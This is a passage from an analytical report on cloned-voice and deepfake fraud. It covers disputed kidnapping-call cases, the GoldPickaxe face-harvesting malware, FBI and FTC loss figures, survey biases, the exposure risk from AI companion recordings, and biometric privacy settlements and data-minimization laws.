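The voice in some of these calls may have been an accomplice acting, not a clone. Criminals staged fake kidnappings by phone long before voice cloning was practical, using an accomplice who sobbed or screamed. Crying hides much of what makes a voice recognizable, and a mother who has just been told "we have your daughter" expects to hear her daughter. Afterward, a victim who has read about voice cloning may attribute the call to it, and may become more certain of the likeness each time she tells the story.

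The survey experiment described earlier gives this objection some support, because the "sister in distress" persuaded many listeners even though the voice was presumably a stranger's.

The mothers' accounts fit the objection well, since each heard a short burst of distress before a man took over the conversation. But a criminal with a voice clone might do the same by playing a prepared clip and cutting it off before the mother could ask a question. The structure of the calls is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

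With a recording of the call, an analyst could compare the voice with the daughter's and look for traces of synthesis, although neither test is conclusive over a bad line. Victims seldom have a recording, because the call comes without warning and most people do not record their calls. The lack of proof therefore does not show that no clone existed, but it is not evidence of cloning either, and the family cases remain unresolved.

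Stress cannot explain every report of a familiar voice. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’* quotes a man who got a call from someone posing as his wife, who said she had forgotten her wallet and needed a credit card to pay for gas. His wife was at home with him, and she drives a Tesla, which doesn't use gas. He kept the caller talking out of curiosity and found the rhythm of the speech slightly odd, but otherwise the voice sounded just like his wife's. He had no reason to panic and could compare the two voices almost directly.

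A man who described the call in a post on X thought the caller was using a voice filter, because the replies came too fast for AI. The distinction matters less than he assumed, since software that makes one person's live speech sound like another's is also a form of voice cloning, and some cloning systems now run in real time on a phone. His account is unverified, and he wished he had recorded the call.

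The fraudsters who targeted Arup almost certainly used AI. Prosecutors allege that AI was used in the executive case and would have to support that claim at any trial. In the other five cases, its use is plausible but unproven. Whether a caller used AI matters for companions because an actor sobbing into a telephone needs no voice sample, though the actor could still use private facts from a companion's transcripts.

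### GoldPickaxe, an app that collected faces

The nearest precedent for an app that gathers biometric data for fraud is GoldPickaxe, malware that collects face data, not voice data. The cybersecurity firm Group-IB disclosed it in 2024. In *Gold Rush is back to APAC*, Group-IB attributes it to a Chinese-speaking gang that it calls GoldFactory.

The malware posed as Thai government apps, including one for pensions. The gang first distributed the iPhone version through TestFlight, Apple's system for testing unfinished apps. After the app was removed from TestFlight, the gang persuaded victims to install a management profile, a file that employers use to control company phones. Victims granted the permissions themselves, so the malware did not need to exploit any flaw in the phone's software.

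The app asked users to scan their face and photograph their identity card. It also intercepted text messages, which banks often use to send login codes, and could route the gang's internet traffic through the victim's phone. The Android version told people to blink, smile, nod, turn their heads and open their mouths, according to *GoldFactory / GoldPickaxe* (2026), an advisory from BGD e-GOV CIRT, the Bangladeshi government's cybersecurity response team. Banks ask for similar movements in liveness checks, meant to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera, so a video of someone making them is much more useful to a criminal than an ordinary photo.

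Group-IB examined the malware and found that it could prompt victims for face scans and identity cards. How the gang used the data is less certain. Group-IB says the gang used face-swapping services to make deepfakes of its victims, but the firm's researchers had not seen a documented case of criminals using the stolen data to get into a bank account. They suspected that the gang logged in from its own Android phones.

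Thai police confirmed that suspicion, saying that criminals installed banking apps on their own devices and used captured face scans to pass the facial checks. This is the best evidence of completed fraud. It does not show that a face swap was necessary, because a criminal might have replayed the victim's video. Group-IB analyst Andrey Polovinkin told the Bangkok Post (2024) that the number of victims and their losses were unknown, but that publicly reported cases included successful logins with stolen biometrics.

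Group-IB's evidence linking GoldPickaxe to Vietnam is weaker. In February 2024, news reports described a Vietnamese victim who lost more than $40,000 after completing a face scan for a malicious app. Because the method was unusual, the firm concluded that GoldPickaxe had "most likely reached Vietnam", but it acknowledged that it had no direct evidence, so other malware may have been responsible. In the same announcement, however, Polovinkin describes GoldPickaxe's arrival in Vietnam as imminent.

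GoldPickaxe reappeared in July 2026. Zimperium's *GoldPickaxe Returns* (2026) describes a new Android version that spread through fake video-streaming websites. Zimperium, which sells protection against such malware, found 19 samples affecting devices in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United States. One sample contained a list of 118 banking apps, apparently chosen for Indonesia.

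The new version can still ask for a face video and an identity card. It can also turn off the phone's face unlock, so that the owner types a PIN into a fake screen, and it lets the gang operate the phone remotely. With that much control, criminals may not need the victim's face. Zimperium warns that they could use the face videos to pass a bank's identity check but does not document a case of this.

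The Bangladeshi advisory, by contrast, describes the whole sequence from face capture to deepfake login as fact. It also explains how a criminal gets a prepared video into a bank's app. Virtual camera software replaces the live camera picture with the video, and the liveness check examines the images but not their source. According to the advisory, criminals in Indonesia have done this with deepfakes.

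BGD e-GOV CIRT also gives an average loss of $1,700 per successful case and estimates the gang's annual take in one region at $3 million or more. These figures imply about 1,800 or more successful cases a year. However, they cover everything the gang does, and the advisory does not give the number of cases that involved a face. It relies heavily on research by security firms, including Group-IB and Zimperium, so it should not count as independent confirmation of their conclusions.

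GoldPickaxe shows that criminals will go to considerable trouble to collect faces when banks accept them as proof of identity. Thailand announced its policy on facial checks in March 2023 and enforced it from July, and Group-IB found the first traces of the malware in early October. If more banks relied on voice logins, voice recordings would probably become more valuable to criminals too.

But the gang asked people for their faces and did not have to steal anything from a legitimate company. It also got each person's identity card, phone number and access to their text messages at the same time. An image from a toy's camera would come with much less of this. A fake companion app is a closer parallel, since users would expect it to ask for the microphone and camera and might talk to it for hours.

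### No fraud traced to a companion

As of early December 2026, no fraud appears to have been publicly traced to a recording or image from an AI companion, talking toy, smart speaker or wearable recorder.

Saleem (2026), in *AI Voice Cloning Scams Are Now Draining As Much As $635,000*, expects voice-cloning scams to become more common as people buy AI glasses and pendants, but gives no example of a scam that used a recording from one of these devices. The $635,000 in the title comes from a warning by Chinese authorities about clones made from five-second clips, and Saleem does not say where the criminals got the clips.

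How reassuring this is depends on how often anyone would trace such a fraud if it happened. Suppose that *N* frauds used companion data and that investigators had a probability *q* of publicly tracing each one, independently of the others. The probability that they would have traced none is

(1 − *q*)*ᴺ*

If investigators traced one fraud in a hundred, the chance of having no traced cases would be 37 percent after 100 frauds and 5 percent after 300. If they traced one in a thousand, the chance would fall to 5 percent only after about 3,000 frauds. These rates are illustrative, but the true rate for distress scams is probably very low. In all three family cases above, nobody has confirmed even what kind of source the criminals used.

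The lack of traced cases is therefore decent evidence against a large wave of such frauds, but poor evidence against scattered ones. A single leak that fed many frauds should be easier to notice, because the people imitated would all have used the same product. But police would have to ask about AI companion use, and in a distress scam they would have to ask the daughter whose voice the caller copied, not the mother who lost the money.

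### What stopped the frauds that failed

Most of the failed calls failed because the target got information from a source the caller did not control. DeStefano's husband told her that Brianna was safe with him before she handed over any money. The man whose "wife" needed a credit card could see his real wife.

Others found out too late to save the first payment. Del Mastro phoned her daughter, who had been at work all day, only after failing to find her at the grocery store where the caller had promised to release her. Brightwell's caller demanded another $30,000, but her grandson and a family friend reached her daughter before Brightwell paid again. The British executive refused a second payment in 2019 because a promised reimbursement had not arrived and the new call came from an Austrian number.

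Callers try to prevent this kind of check. Del Mastro's caller asked whether anyone was with her and ordered her not to speak. The "Lawyer Call" script allegedly contained language to discourage employees from discussing the matter with colleagues. The 2019 caller set a one-hour deadline.

Fraudsters who target companies can also fake the confirmation an employee looks for. The Arup worker was suspicious until he saw his colleagues on a video call that the fraudsters had arranged. In the executive case, an employee who sought reassurance from the lawyer would have been talking to another impostor. A check is only useful if the person who receives the call chooses how to make it, for example by hanging up and ringing a number already saved in their phone. The number shown on an incoming call proves little, because criminals can fake it.

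Kimberly Hyun, a marketing researcher at the University of Cincinnati who studies how voices persuade, recommends a code word known only to the two people concerned. Nobody tried one in the seven cases, but something similar worked at Ferrari in July 2024. An executive there became suspicious of a caller who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and the caller hung up when asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier.

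For people who use AI companions, a family code word is safer if it is arbitrary and chosen away from any listening device. The name of a first pet could easily appear in a chat log or a toy's transcript, and so could a word agreed on near a listening device. Even with a safer word, a frightened parent may forget to ask for it or accept an excuse when the "child" is too upset to answer.

Delaying payment helps because it gives the family time to reach the person supposedly in trouble. Once the money has been sent, speed matters more. Italian authorities got Moratti's transfers frozen in a Dutch account. Cash and cryptocurrency are much harder to recover. Brightwell paid in cash, and the defendants in the executive case allegedly converted the proceeds into cryptocurrency.

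Calling back and using code words do nothing against GoldPickaxe, because the criminals deceive a bank's software and the customer may never get a call. The customer's best chance is to refuse the app's request for a face scan. After that, the bank has to stop the fraud. BGD e-GOV CIRT advises banks to check for virtual cameras and tampered phones, and not to rely on a selfie and an identity card alone.

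## How large cloned-voice fraud is and what companion data could add

Publicly documented frauds are too few to show how common cloned voices are. The nearest thing to a U.S. count comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where people report online crime to the FBI. In 2025, IC3 began labeling complaints that mention AI. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 of them, with losses of about $893 million. They made up 2.2 percent of the year's complaints and 4.3 percent of its losses. Callers posing as a relative probably took very little of that money.

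### Where the $893 million went

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | Share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | $632.0 million | 70.7% |
| Business email fraud | $30.3 million | 3.4% |
| Tech support fraud | $19.5 million | 2.2% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19.0 million | 2.1% |
| All other listed types | $97.8 million | 10.9% |
| Not listed under any type | $94.8 million | 10.6% |

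The last row is the difference between the FBI's total and the sum of its categories, and the FBI does not explain this difference. The gap is wider for complaints, where the categories account for only 13,496 of the 22,364.

Investment fraud makes up most of the total, and the people who commit it have little use for a private person's voice. The FBI describes fraudsters who use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, or to fake endorsements by celebrities and chief executives. Anyone can find recordings of celebrities. About $659 million of the AI-related losses, or 74 percent, also involved cryptocurrency, which again suggests fake trading platforms more than calls imitating a relative in distress.

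In business email fraud, a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier and asks for a wire transfer. The criminal may use AI to write the email, imitate a voice on a follow-up call, or do both, and the FBI does not separate these uses.

Distress scams fall under romance and confidence fraud. The FBI says victims "claimed losses over $5 million in 2025 to distress scams". If all of those losses were AI-related, they would make up about 0.6 percent of the $893 million AI-related total. AARP, which represents older Americans, illustrates that total with two examples, cloned voices in family distress calls and deepfakes in investment schemes. The two differ greatly in size, with AI-related investment losses more than 100 times the distress figure.

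The $5 million may even include cases that did not involve AI. The FBI introduces distress scams as calls that use voice cloning, but it does not say that the figure is limited to such calls, though it specifies an AI connection in nearby sentences about other frauds. Money's *The Scam Targeting Grandparents That Cost Victims More Than $5 Million* (2026) applies the figure to grandparent scams in general.

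A comparison with the previous year supports that reading. The FBI's *2024 IC3 Annual Report* lists 357 complaints about emergency scams of all kinds, with losses of $2.7 million, or about $7,600 each. At that average, $5 million in losses would take about 660 complaints. But the FBI lists only 626 AI-related complaints for the whole romance and confidence category in 2025, some of which must concern romance. Either the $5 million includes calls without AI, or the average loss rose sharply. Because of the missing complaints in the FBI's table, the comparison is suggestive rather than conclusive.

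The distress figure may also leave out some fake kidnappings. IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type, so it may record a threat to harm a daughter unless her mother pays as extortion. AI-related extortion losses were $2.9 million, and that category also includes threats to publish sexual images. Adding all $2.9 million to the distress figure would bring it to only about $8 million.

### How a complaint gets the AI label

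IC3 defines a complaint as "AI Related" if the information in it refers to artificial intelligence. Analysts review complaints where appropriate and can assign a crime type or adjust the loss, but the FBI does not describe a test of whether the criminal used AI. Testing a distress call would require a recording, which victims seldom have.

The count can therefore be too high. A mother who heard an actor sobbing may report a voice clone because she has read about voice cloning. A man who loses $50,000 on a fake "AI trading bot" also fits the definition, even if the fraudsters typed every message themselves. In either case, the total includes the whole loss, however little AI contributed to it.

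The count can also be too low, because a victim may not notice that AI was involved or think to mention it. Prosecutors allege that the men accused of impersonating chief executives took $129 million between 2024 and 2026, more than four times the AI-related business email losses reported for 2025. Some of that money was lost in other years or outside the United States, but the comparison suggests that IC3's label misses large cases.

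The FBI makes a weaker argument for an undercount. Investment fraud cost victims more than $8 billion, but they connected only $632 million of that with AI, and the FBI concludes that many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. But the figures would be the same if most of the fraudsters had not used AI.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", but it may not be a floor, because the definition does not ensure that every labeled complaint involved AI. The FBI also has no AI totals for earlier years, so readers cannot tell from this figure whether such fraud is growing.

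### Impostor scams and unreported losses

The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, collects more reports of impostors, but its main figures do not count cloned-voice scams separately. According to the FTC (2026), people reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Scammers posing as businesses took nearly $1 billion, and those posing as government agencies took about $920 million. Quartz (2026) reports that about four in five people who reported an impostor had lost nothing, and that the median loss among the others was $700.

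Many impostor scams are texts or emails from a supposed bank and involve no voice. ZapScam's *AI Voice Cloning Scams* lists the previous year's impostor losses, $2.95 billion, among its key statistics on the grounds that the category includes voice cloning. That is true, but it makes the number an extremely loose upper limit on reported losses from voice cloning. The FBI and FTC totals also cannot be added, because the FTC's database includes some of the FBI's complaints.

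Both agencies miss most fraud because most victims never report it. The FTC's report on older adults (2025) describes a study that compared customer records from nine of the agency's enforcement cases with the complaints in its database. In cases where the average loss was below $1,000, 2.0 percent of victims had complained, compared with 6.7 percent in cases where it was higher. Applying these rates to all reported fraud in 2024 raises the total from $12.8 billion to $196 billion. Assuming that everyone who lost at least $10,000 reported it lowers the estimate to $31 billion. The FTC gives both estimates because none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more.

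The same adjustment gives a rough estimate of losses from distress scams. If the FBI's $5 million were 6.7 percent of the true losses, Americans would have lost about $75 million in 2025, and if it were 2 percent, they would have lost $250 million. The share reported to the FBI could be even lower, because the study counted complaints to any agency or organization that feeds the FTC's database, while the $5 million covers only losses reported to the FBI. But these estimates probably include calls in which nobody cloned a voice.

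### Surveys of people who say they got such a call

Cloned-voice calls appear far more common in surveys than in complaints. In 2023, the security software company McAfee surveyed about 7,000 adults in seven countries. Ten percent said that an AI voice scam had happened to them, and another 15 percent said that one had happened to someone they knew. McAfee combined the two groups when it announced that one in four had experienced such a scam.

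Asking about acquaintances can inflate a small number enormously. Suppose that 1 percent of people have had such a call, and that each person would hear about it if it happened to any of 20 friends and relatives. If the calls strike independently, the share of people who could answer yes for themselves or someone they know is

1 − 0.99²¹ ≈ 19 percent

Starling Bank published a British survey in September 2024 to promote family code words. It asked people only about themselves, yet 28 percent of about 3,000 adults said that a voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year, which would be about 15 million people in the UK. "Targeted" includes calls nobody believed. Nearly half of the respondents had not known that such scams existed, so some may have learned about voice cloning from the survey and then remembered an odd call. A high number suited both sponsors, since McAfee sells protection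 against scams and Starling was running a campaign about them.

Respondents also cannot reliably tell which callers were synthetic, as *Can You Tell It's AI?* and the larger survey experiment showed. Suppose five out of 100 scam calls use a synthetic voice. If people recognized 70 percent of the AI callers and 46 percent of the human ones, as in the survey experiment, and mistook the rest of the human callers for AI, they would report about 55 AI calls, about 51 of them wrongly. People would probably be less suspicious if they had not just been asked to look for AI, but a survey about voice cloning also prompts them to think of it. I would therefore treat both surveys as evidence that people worry about cloned voices, not as estimates of how often criminals use them.

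### Recordings of unwanted calls

Researchers could avoid relying on victims' guesses by recording scam calls and testing whether the voices are cloned. They already record unwanted calls with telephone honeypots, which are collections of numbers that exist only to answer unknown callers. *Robocalls* (2026) reviews several of these projects. One used up to 66,606 lines and received nearly 1.5 million unsolicited calls in 11 months. Another collected 232,723 robocalls over 23 months and produced a method for extracting what callers said. A follow-up in 2025 covered about 3 million calls.

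No published study appears to have measured what share of distress calls use a cloned voice. Existing honeypots are poorly suited to measuring this because they rely on unused phone numbers, which mostly attract mass calls, while a scammer imitating a particular grandson would call his grandmother. Many automated calls also use ordinary text-to-speech. Software might detect that a voice is synthetic, but researchers would need to know whom it is supposed to sound like to establish that it is a clone.

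A more useful study would record the calls that older volunteers receive from unknown numbers and compare the voices with samples supplied by their relatives. It would need many volunteers to catch even a few distress calls. Its clone detector would also have to make very few mistakes. If one call in 1,000 used a clone, a detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would produce about ten false alarms for every real case.

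### How many more voices a companion leak would expose

Nobody has measured how often criminals use cloned voices, or traced one to an AI companion, so the effect of companion data on fraud can't be estimated from counts. But it is possible to estimate how many people's voices a leak would make available for the first time.

Let *p* be the share of people with public audio, *c* the share whose recordings a companion maker holds, and *L* the chance that those recordings leak. If the three are independent, companion data exposes a further share of the population equal to

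*c* × *L* × (1 − *p*)

The factor (1 − *p*) removes people whose voices a criminal could already find in public. The inputs below are illustrative assumptions.

| | General population | Young children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public audio, *p* | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Recordings held by a companion maker, *c* | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a leak, *L* | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Voices already exposed | 70% | 20% |
| Added by companion data | 0.45 percentage points | 1.2 percentage points |
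| Increase in the number exposed | 0.6% | 6% |

In a population of a million, companion data would expose 4,500 more people under the first set of assumptions and 12,000 more under the second. Both numbers are small mainly because *L* is small. If every companion maker's recordings leaked, exposure would rise by 9 percentage points in the general population and 24 among young children.

The averages don't show how uneven the harm would be. If one company held all the recordings, there would be a 95 percent chance of no leak and a 5 percent chance of a leak that newly exposed 90,000 people in every million. If 5 percent is the chance of a leak in a single year, and each year's risk is independent, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is about 40 percent. The added exposure for the general population would then be about 3.6 percentage points, assuming the company kept the recordings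 throughout.

The assumption that companion use is independent of posting videos online is questionable. People who talk to AI companions may post more videos of themselves, in which case a leak would add fewer new voices, or they may be more isolated than average and post less. For children, the number of new voices depends largely on whether parents who buy talking toys also put family videos online. The share *c* should also include relatives and visitors whom a device records.

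The formula overstates what companions add because it treats everyone without public audio as otherwise safe. A criminal can also get a voice by calling the person and recording the answer. The National Consumers League's fraud site suggests avoiding a personal voicemail greeting for this reason (*Generative AI is fueling sophisticated impersonation scams*). Leaks from other companies can expose voices too, as the Mercor theft did.

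In another respect, the formula understates the contribution of companions, because it excludes leaks about people who already have public audio. Such a leak could still supply a phone number, a sister's name or a travel plan. On the same assumptions, leaks would affect 1.5 percent of the population (*c* × *L*), including people with public audio. If private facts help a scam more than a slightly better clone does, as the experiments suggest, that 1.5 percent may be the more relevant figure.

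Neither percentage is a rate of fraud. A criminal still has to obtain the leaked files, pick out a voice, find a relative with money and make a convincing call. If criminals tried this with one in 1,000 newly exposed voices, there would be 4.5 attempts per million people in the general population, and some would fail. There is no good evidence for that rate either, and a cheap automated system for matching leaked voices to relatives' phone numbers could raise it considerably.

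## What settlements and data-minimization rules have changed

Data minimization is the legal duty to collect only the data needed for a purpose and to delete it once that purpose is served. The reasoning is that criminals cannot steal a recording the company has deleted, and the company cannot sell it if it goes bankrupt. In the estimate above, minimization would reduce *c*, the share of people whose recordings a companion maker holds.

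Since 2021, technology companies have agreed to pay about $3.7 billion to settle the best-known American cases about stored voices and faces. The settlements that account for most of that money placed few new limits on what the companies may keep.

### The settlements compared

| Payer | Year | Amount | Law | Voice or face | Deletion or design changes required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
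| Facebook | 2021 | $650 million | BIPA | Face | Face recognition off by default; old face scans deleted unless users consent again |
| Meta, for Instagram | 2023 | $68.5 million | BIPA | Face | None reported |
| Amazon, for Alexa | 2023 | $25 million | Federal children's privacy law | Voice | Limits on keeping children's data; some deletion |
| Meta, to Texas | 2024 | $1.4 billion | Texas biometric and consumer laws | Face | An order to obey those laws; no deletion reported |
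| Google, to Texas | 2025 | $1.375 billion | Texas biometric law and others | Both, plus location and browsing data | None, according to Google |
| Apple, for Siri | 2025 | $95 million | Wiretapping and privacy laws | Voice | Confirmed deletion of recordings from before October 2019 |
| Clearview AI | 2025, overturned 2026 | 23% stake, worth about $52 million | BIPA and others | Face | None |
| Google, for Assistant | 2026 | $68 million | Wiretapping, privacy and contract law | Voice | None |

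The Facebook and Instagram settlements resolved claims under BIPA, the Illinois law on voiceprints and face scans. The Illinois claims against Clearview were also brought under BIPA. The law firm Proskauer lists another BIPA settlement, for $100 million, over a Google Photos feature that grouped pictures by face. All four cases concern faces, while the three settlements that concern only voices are based on other laws. In the Google Assistant case, none of the ten claims listed in the parties' *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2026) is under BIPA.

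Those three voice settlements total $188 million, less than a tenth of what Meta has agreed to pay over faces. One likely reason is that it is hard for a large group to sue over accidental recordings. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval* that the judge let buyers of Google devices sue together over broken promises. She did not let users whose speech the devices had recorded by mistake sue as a group, although the settlement later covered them too. Facebook, by contrast, had a database of the face scans it was accused of making.

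A settlement does not establish fault, and a judge who approves one decides only whether its terms are fair to the people it covers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* told Google Assistant users that the deal "does not mean that any law was broken". Public statements can make this less clear. In the Texas Attorney General's announcement of the Google deal, Ken Paxton said that Google had secretly tracked people's voiceprints and that he had "fought back and won". The Texas Tribune's *Ken Paxton says Google will pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle privacy suit* (2025) reports Google's position that it admitted no wrongdoing and did not have to change any product.

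### What the companies had to change

Facebook had to change the most. Its Tag Suggestions feature scanned uploaded photos for faces and suggested names for them. The judge rejected the first settlement, partly because it did not seem to require meaningful changes. Under the revised settlement in *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2021), Facebook added $100 million and turned face recognition off for everyone who had not opted in. It also agreed to delete the face scans of Illinois class members unless they consented again after a separate explanation, and to delete the scans of any who had been inactive for three years. A Facebook manager testified that the new default would apply worldwide.

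Later in 2021, Facebook announced that it would shut down the whole system and delete the face scans of more than a billion people, which the settlement did not require (Fortune, 2024). The digital rights group EFF points out that the shutdown came only months after the settlement, so the lawsuit probably contributed. It is the largest known deletion of biometric data by a consumer company, but it did little to prevent face swaps, because Facebook kept the photos from which they can be made.

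Apple's settlement in *Lopez v. Apple, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) concerned recordings, which a voice cloner needs. It covers people whose private conversations Apple obtained when Siri activated by mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Apple must "confirm" the deletion of Siri recordings collected before October 2019. *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit* reports that Apple agreed to delete them permanently. The two accounts leave it unclear whether the recordings still existed when Apple signed.

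Apple made the more important changes years before the settlement. Axios' *How to claim part of Apple's $95 million Siri lawsuit settlement* (2025) reports that in 2019 Apple apologized and suspended the program in which contractors listened to Siri recordings. Apple also stopped keeping Siri audio by default that year. Press reports about the contractors had forced Apple to act, so the settlement accounts for little of the change.

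Google's settlement over its Assistant provides only money and gives Google no new duty to delete recordings. About 1.49 million people filed claims. Rijo expects device buyers to get roughly $18 to $56 each and people whose speech Google recorded to get $2 to $10, while the lawyers receive $22.7 million.

Amazon's settlement over children's Alexa recordings had the smallest payment in the table but some of the strictest terms on stored speech. In 2023, federal regulators accused the company of keeping the recordings indefinitely by default and of not fully honoring parents' deletion requests. Captain Compliance's *Google's $68 Million Google Assistant Privacy Settlement* describes the outcome as a $25 million penalty with requirements on retention and deletion. Amazon had to delete inactive child profiles and certain recordings, and could not use that data to train its software. It denied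 breaking the law.

Texas got far more money but much weaker terms. The Texas Attorney General announced that Meta would pay its $1.4 billion over five years, or $280 million a year, about 0.2 percent of Meta's 2023 revenue. According to Vinson & Elkins' *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent*, the judgment also orders Meta not to violate the state's biometric and consumer protection laws, but Meta already had to obey those laws.

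The judgment also restricts the state. Meta can tell the attorney general about a planned use of biometric data, and if he does not object then, he can object later only if circumstances change or Meta misled him. ZwillGen's *Don't Mess With Texas* (2024) adds that even if Meta tells him nothing, he must give the company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. These terms could encourage Meta to consult the state early, but they also give Meta protections that other companies lack.

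Clearview, which sells a search engine for faces, collected photos from public websites and turned them into face scans. It could not afford a large payment, so it offered the people in the photos a 23 percent stake in the company to settle their case. Bloomberg Tax's *Clearview AI Gets Settlement Approved in Face-Scan Privacy Case* (2025) reports that the judge valued the stake at $51.75 million. The federal appeals court in Chicago overturned the approval in July 2026. Writing for the court in *In re Clearview AI*, Hamilton (2026) explained that nobody had separately represented the people outside the four favored states, who would have received the smallest shares.

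Clearview's 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union changed its business more than its separate $52 million settlement, which placed no limits on the company's operations. The ACLU settlement bars Clearview from giving private customers access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, and it lets Illinois residents opt out. Clearview now sells only to government agencies and their contractors.

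### What the minimization rules require

Each settlement binds only one company, while general data-minimization rules apply to every company within their scope. Only some of those rules cover recordings.

| Rule | Covers recordings? | When the company must delete | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIPA (Illinois) | Disputed; clearly covers voiceprints | When the purpose is served, or three years after the last interaction, whichever is first | Anyone whose rights a company violates |
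| US children's privacy rule | Yes, if they contain a child's voice | When the specific purpose no longer reasonably needs them | Federal Trade Commission and states |
| European data protection regulation | Yes | When the purpose no longer needs them | National regulators and individuals |
| Maryland privacy law | Yes, less strictly than voiceprints | On request; otherwise no fixed deadline | State attorney general |

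**BIPA** has the only fixed deadline of the four. A missed deadline is easy to prove, but each new conversation restarts the three years.

The FTC's children's privacy rule implements the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law covering children under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to others that know a user is under 13. Amendments to the rule took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026, to comply with most of them. The rule already treated an audio file of a child's voice as personal information, and the amendments added biometric identifiers, including voiceprints and face templates.

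A company must get a parent's consent before collecting such data, and separate consent before disclosing it to others unless the service cannot work without the disclosure. It may keep the data only as long as is reasonably necessary for the specific purpose it was collected for, and never indefinitely. It must also publish a written policy that states why it collects the data, why the business needs to keep it, and when it will be deleted. Miko would need to justify its stated limit of up to three years after a toy's last use in the same way.

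The amended rule also has an exception under which a company may collect a recording of a child's voice without a parent's consent if it takes no other personal information, uses the recording only to answer the child's request, and deletes it immediately afterward. A toy maker can thus avoid some paperwork by not keeping the recording. The exception does not cover a toy that builds a profile of the child or keeps the audio to improve its software.

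Europe's GDPR is broader. Personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose, and a company may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. A recording linked to a user's account is personal data whether or not anyone computes a voiceprint from it. If the company uses a voiceprint to identify people, it normally needs their explicit consent or another specific exemption.

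The regulation sets no fixed retention period. Each company has to choose one and be ready to justify it, and regulators can fine violators up to €20 million or 4 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. This flexibility suits different products, but it makes violations harder to spot than a missed three-year deadline. A companion maker might argue that it needs a year of recordings to improve speech recognition, and a regulator would have to show that less would be enough.

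Maryland's law, which began to apply to companies' use of data in April 2026, is stricter than most American state laws because it relies less on consent. A company may collect only the personal data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product the customer asked for. It may collect sensitive data, including voiceprints and data about a known child, only when strictly necessary, and may not sell that data even with the customer's permission.

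An ordinary recording of an adult does not count as biometric data under Maryland's law, so it gets only the weaker protection. The law also leaves out many small companies, since it generally applies only to those that handle the data of at least 35,000 Maryland consumers, or 10,000 if they earn enough from selling data. A new toy maker with weak security could easily fall below those thresholds.

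### Evidence that rules change conduct

The clearest forced deletion of voice data happened at Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. From January 2017, its telephone system asked callers to repeat "my voice is my password" and made voiceprints from their answers. After Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, complained, the data protection regulator found in May 2019 that the tax authority had neither explained the system properly nor given callers a real choice, so their consent was invalid. The regulator ordered the authority to delete, within 28 days, the voiceprints that lacked valid consent.

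The tax authority deleted about five million voiceprints and kept those of people who had since confirmed their consent. The process took less than two and a half years from the system's launch, a fraction of the time the American cases took. But the order covered only voiceprints, so it gave the authority no new reason to delete ordinary recordings of telephone calls.

Sony's robot dog, Aibo, is closer to an AI companion. It has a camera in its nose and recognizes familiar faces so it can behave differently toward them. Sony does not sell it in Illinois and has explained that its face data may count as biometric information under BIPA. Sony could have asked buyers for written consent, but visitors were probably the harder problem, since a robot that looks for familiar faces also scans visitors who have not given written consent.

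Other companies have withheld features rather than whole products. In 2018, Google did not offer users in Illinois and Texas an app feature that matched selfies with museum portraits. Meta turned off some face filters in both states in 2022, though it denied that they used face recognition. In December 2025, Amazon gave its Ring doorbells a feature that recognizes visitors, but did not offer it in either state.

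These examples show that biometric laws affect what companies sell, even before anyone sues. They also show that companies can comply cheaply by withdrawing a product from one or two states and leaving it unchanged elsewhere. Aibo still scans faces in Ohio, for example. Facebook's change of default was more valuable because it applied everywhere.

Italy's data protection authority has acted directly against an AI companion, Replika, made by the American company Luka. It ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data in February 2023 and fined it €5 million in April 2025. It found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using the data, had described its practices inadequately and had not checked users' ages. Luka added an age check, but the authority found it still deficient two years later. The case shows that regulators can act against a foreign companion app, but it does not show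 that Luka now keeps less speech, because the main findings were about other duties.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer et al., 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. The European companies reduced the data they stored by 26 percent relative to the American ones. This is unusually direct evidence that a privacy law can reduce the amount of data available to steal, although it does not show how much of the reduction was personal data, let alone speech.

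Compliance with the American children's privacy law has been much worse. In *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (2018), Reyes and colleagues ran 5,855 popular free children's apps on Android phones and recorded what the apps transmitted. Most were potentially breaking the law, mainly because of other companies' software built into them. Talking toys could have a similar problem, since they also depend on outside companies for transcription and language models. The study predates the amended rule, and nobody has yet measured that rule's effects on this scale.

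### How short a deadline has to be

When use is steady, the amount of stored speech falls in proportion to the retention period. A company that cuts the period from a year to 30 days will hold about 92 percent less. But a cloner needs only a few seconds of speech from each person, so the number of people exposed falls much less.

Suppose a user talks to a companion at random times, on average *r* times a day, and the company deletes each recording after *T* days. If a thief copies everything on the server at one moment, the chance that it contains at least one recording of that user is

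1 − *e*⁻ʳᵀ

| Retention period | Daily user | Weekly user | Weekly user who stopped six months ago |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One year | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 30 days | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0% |
| One day | 63% | 13% | 0% |
| One hour | 4% | 0.6% | 0% |

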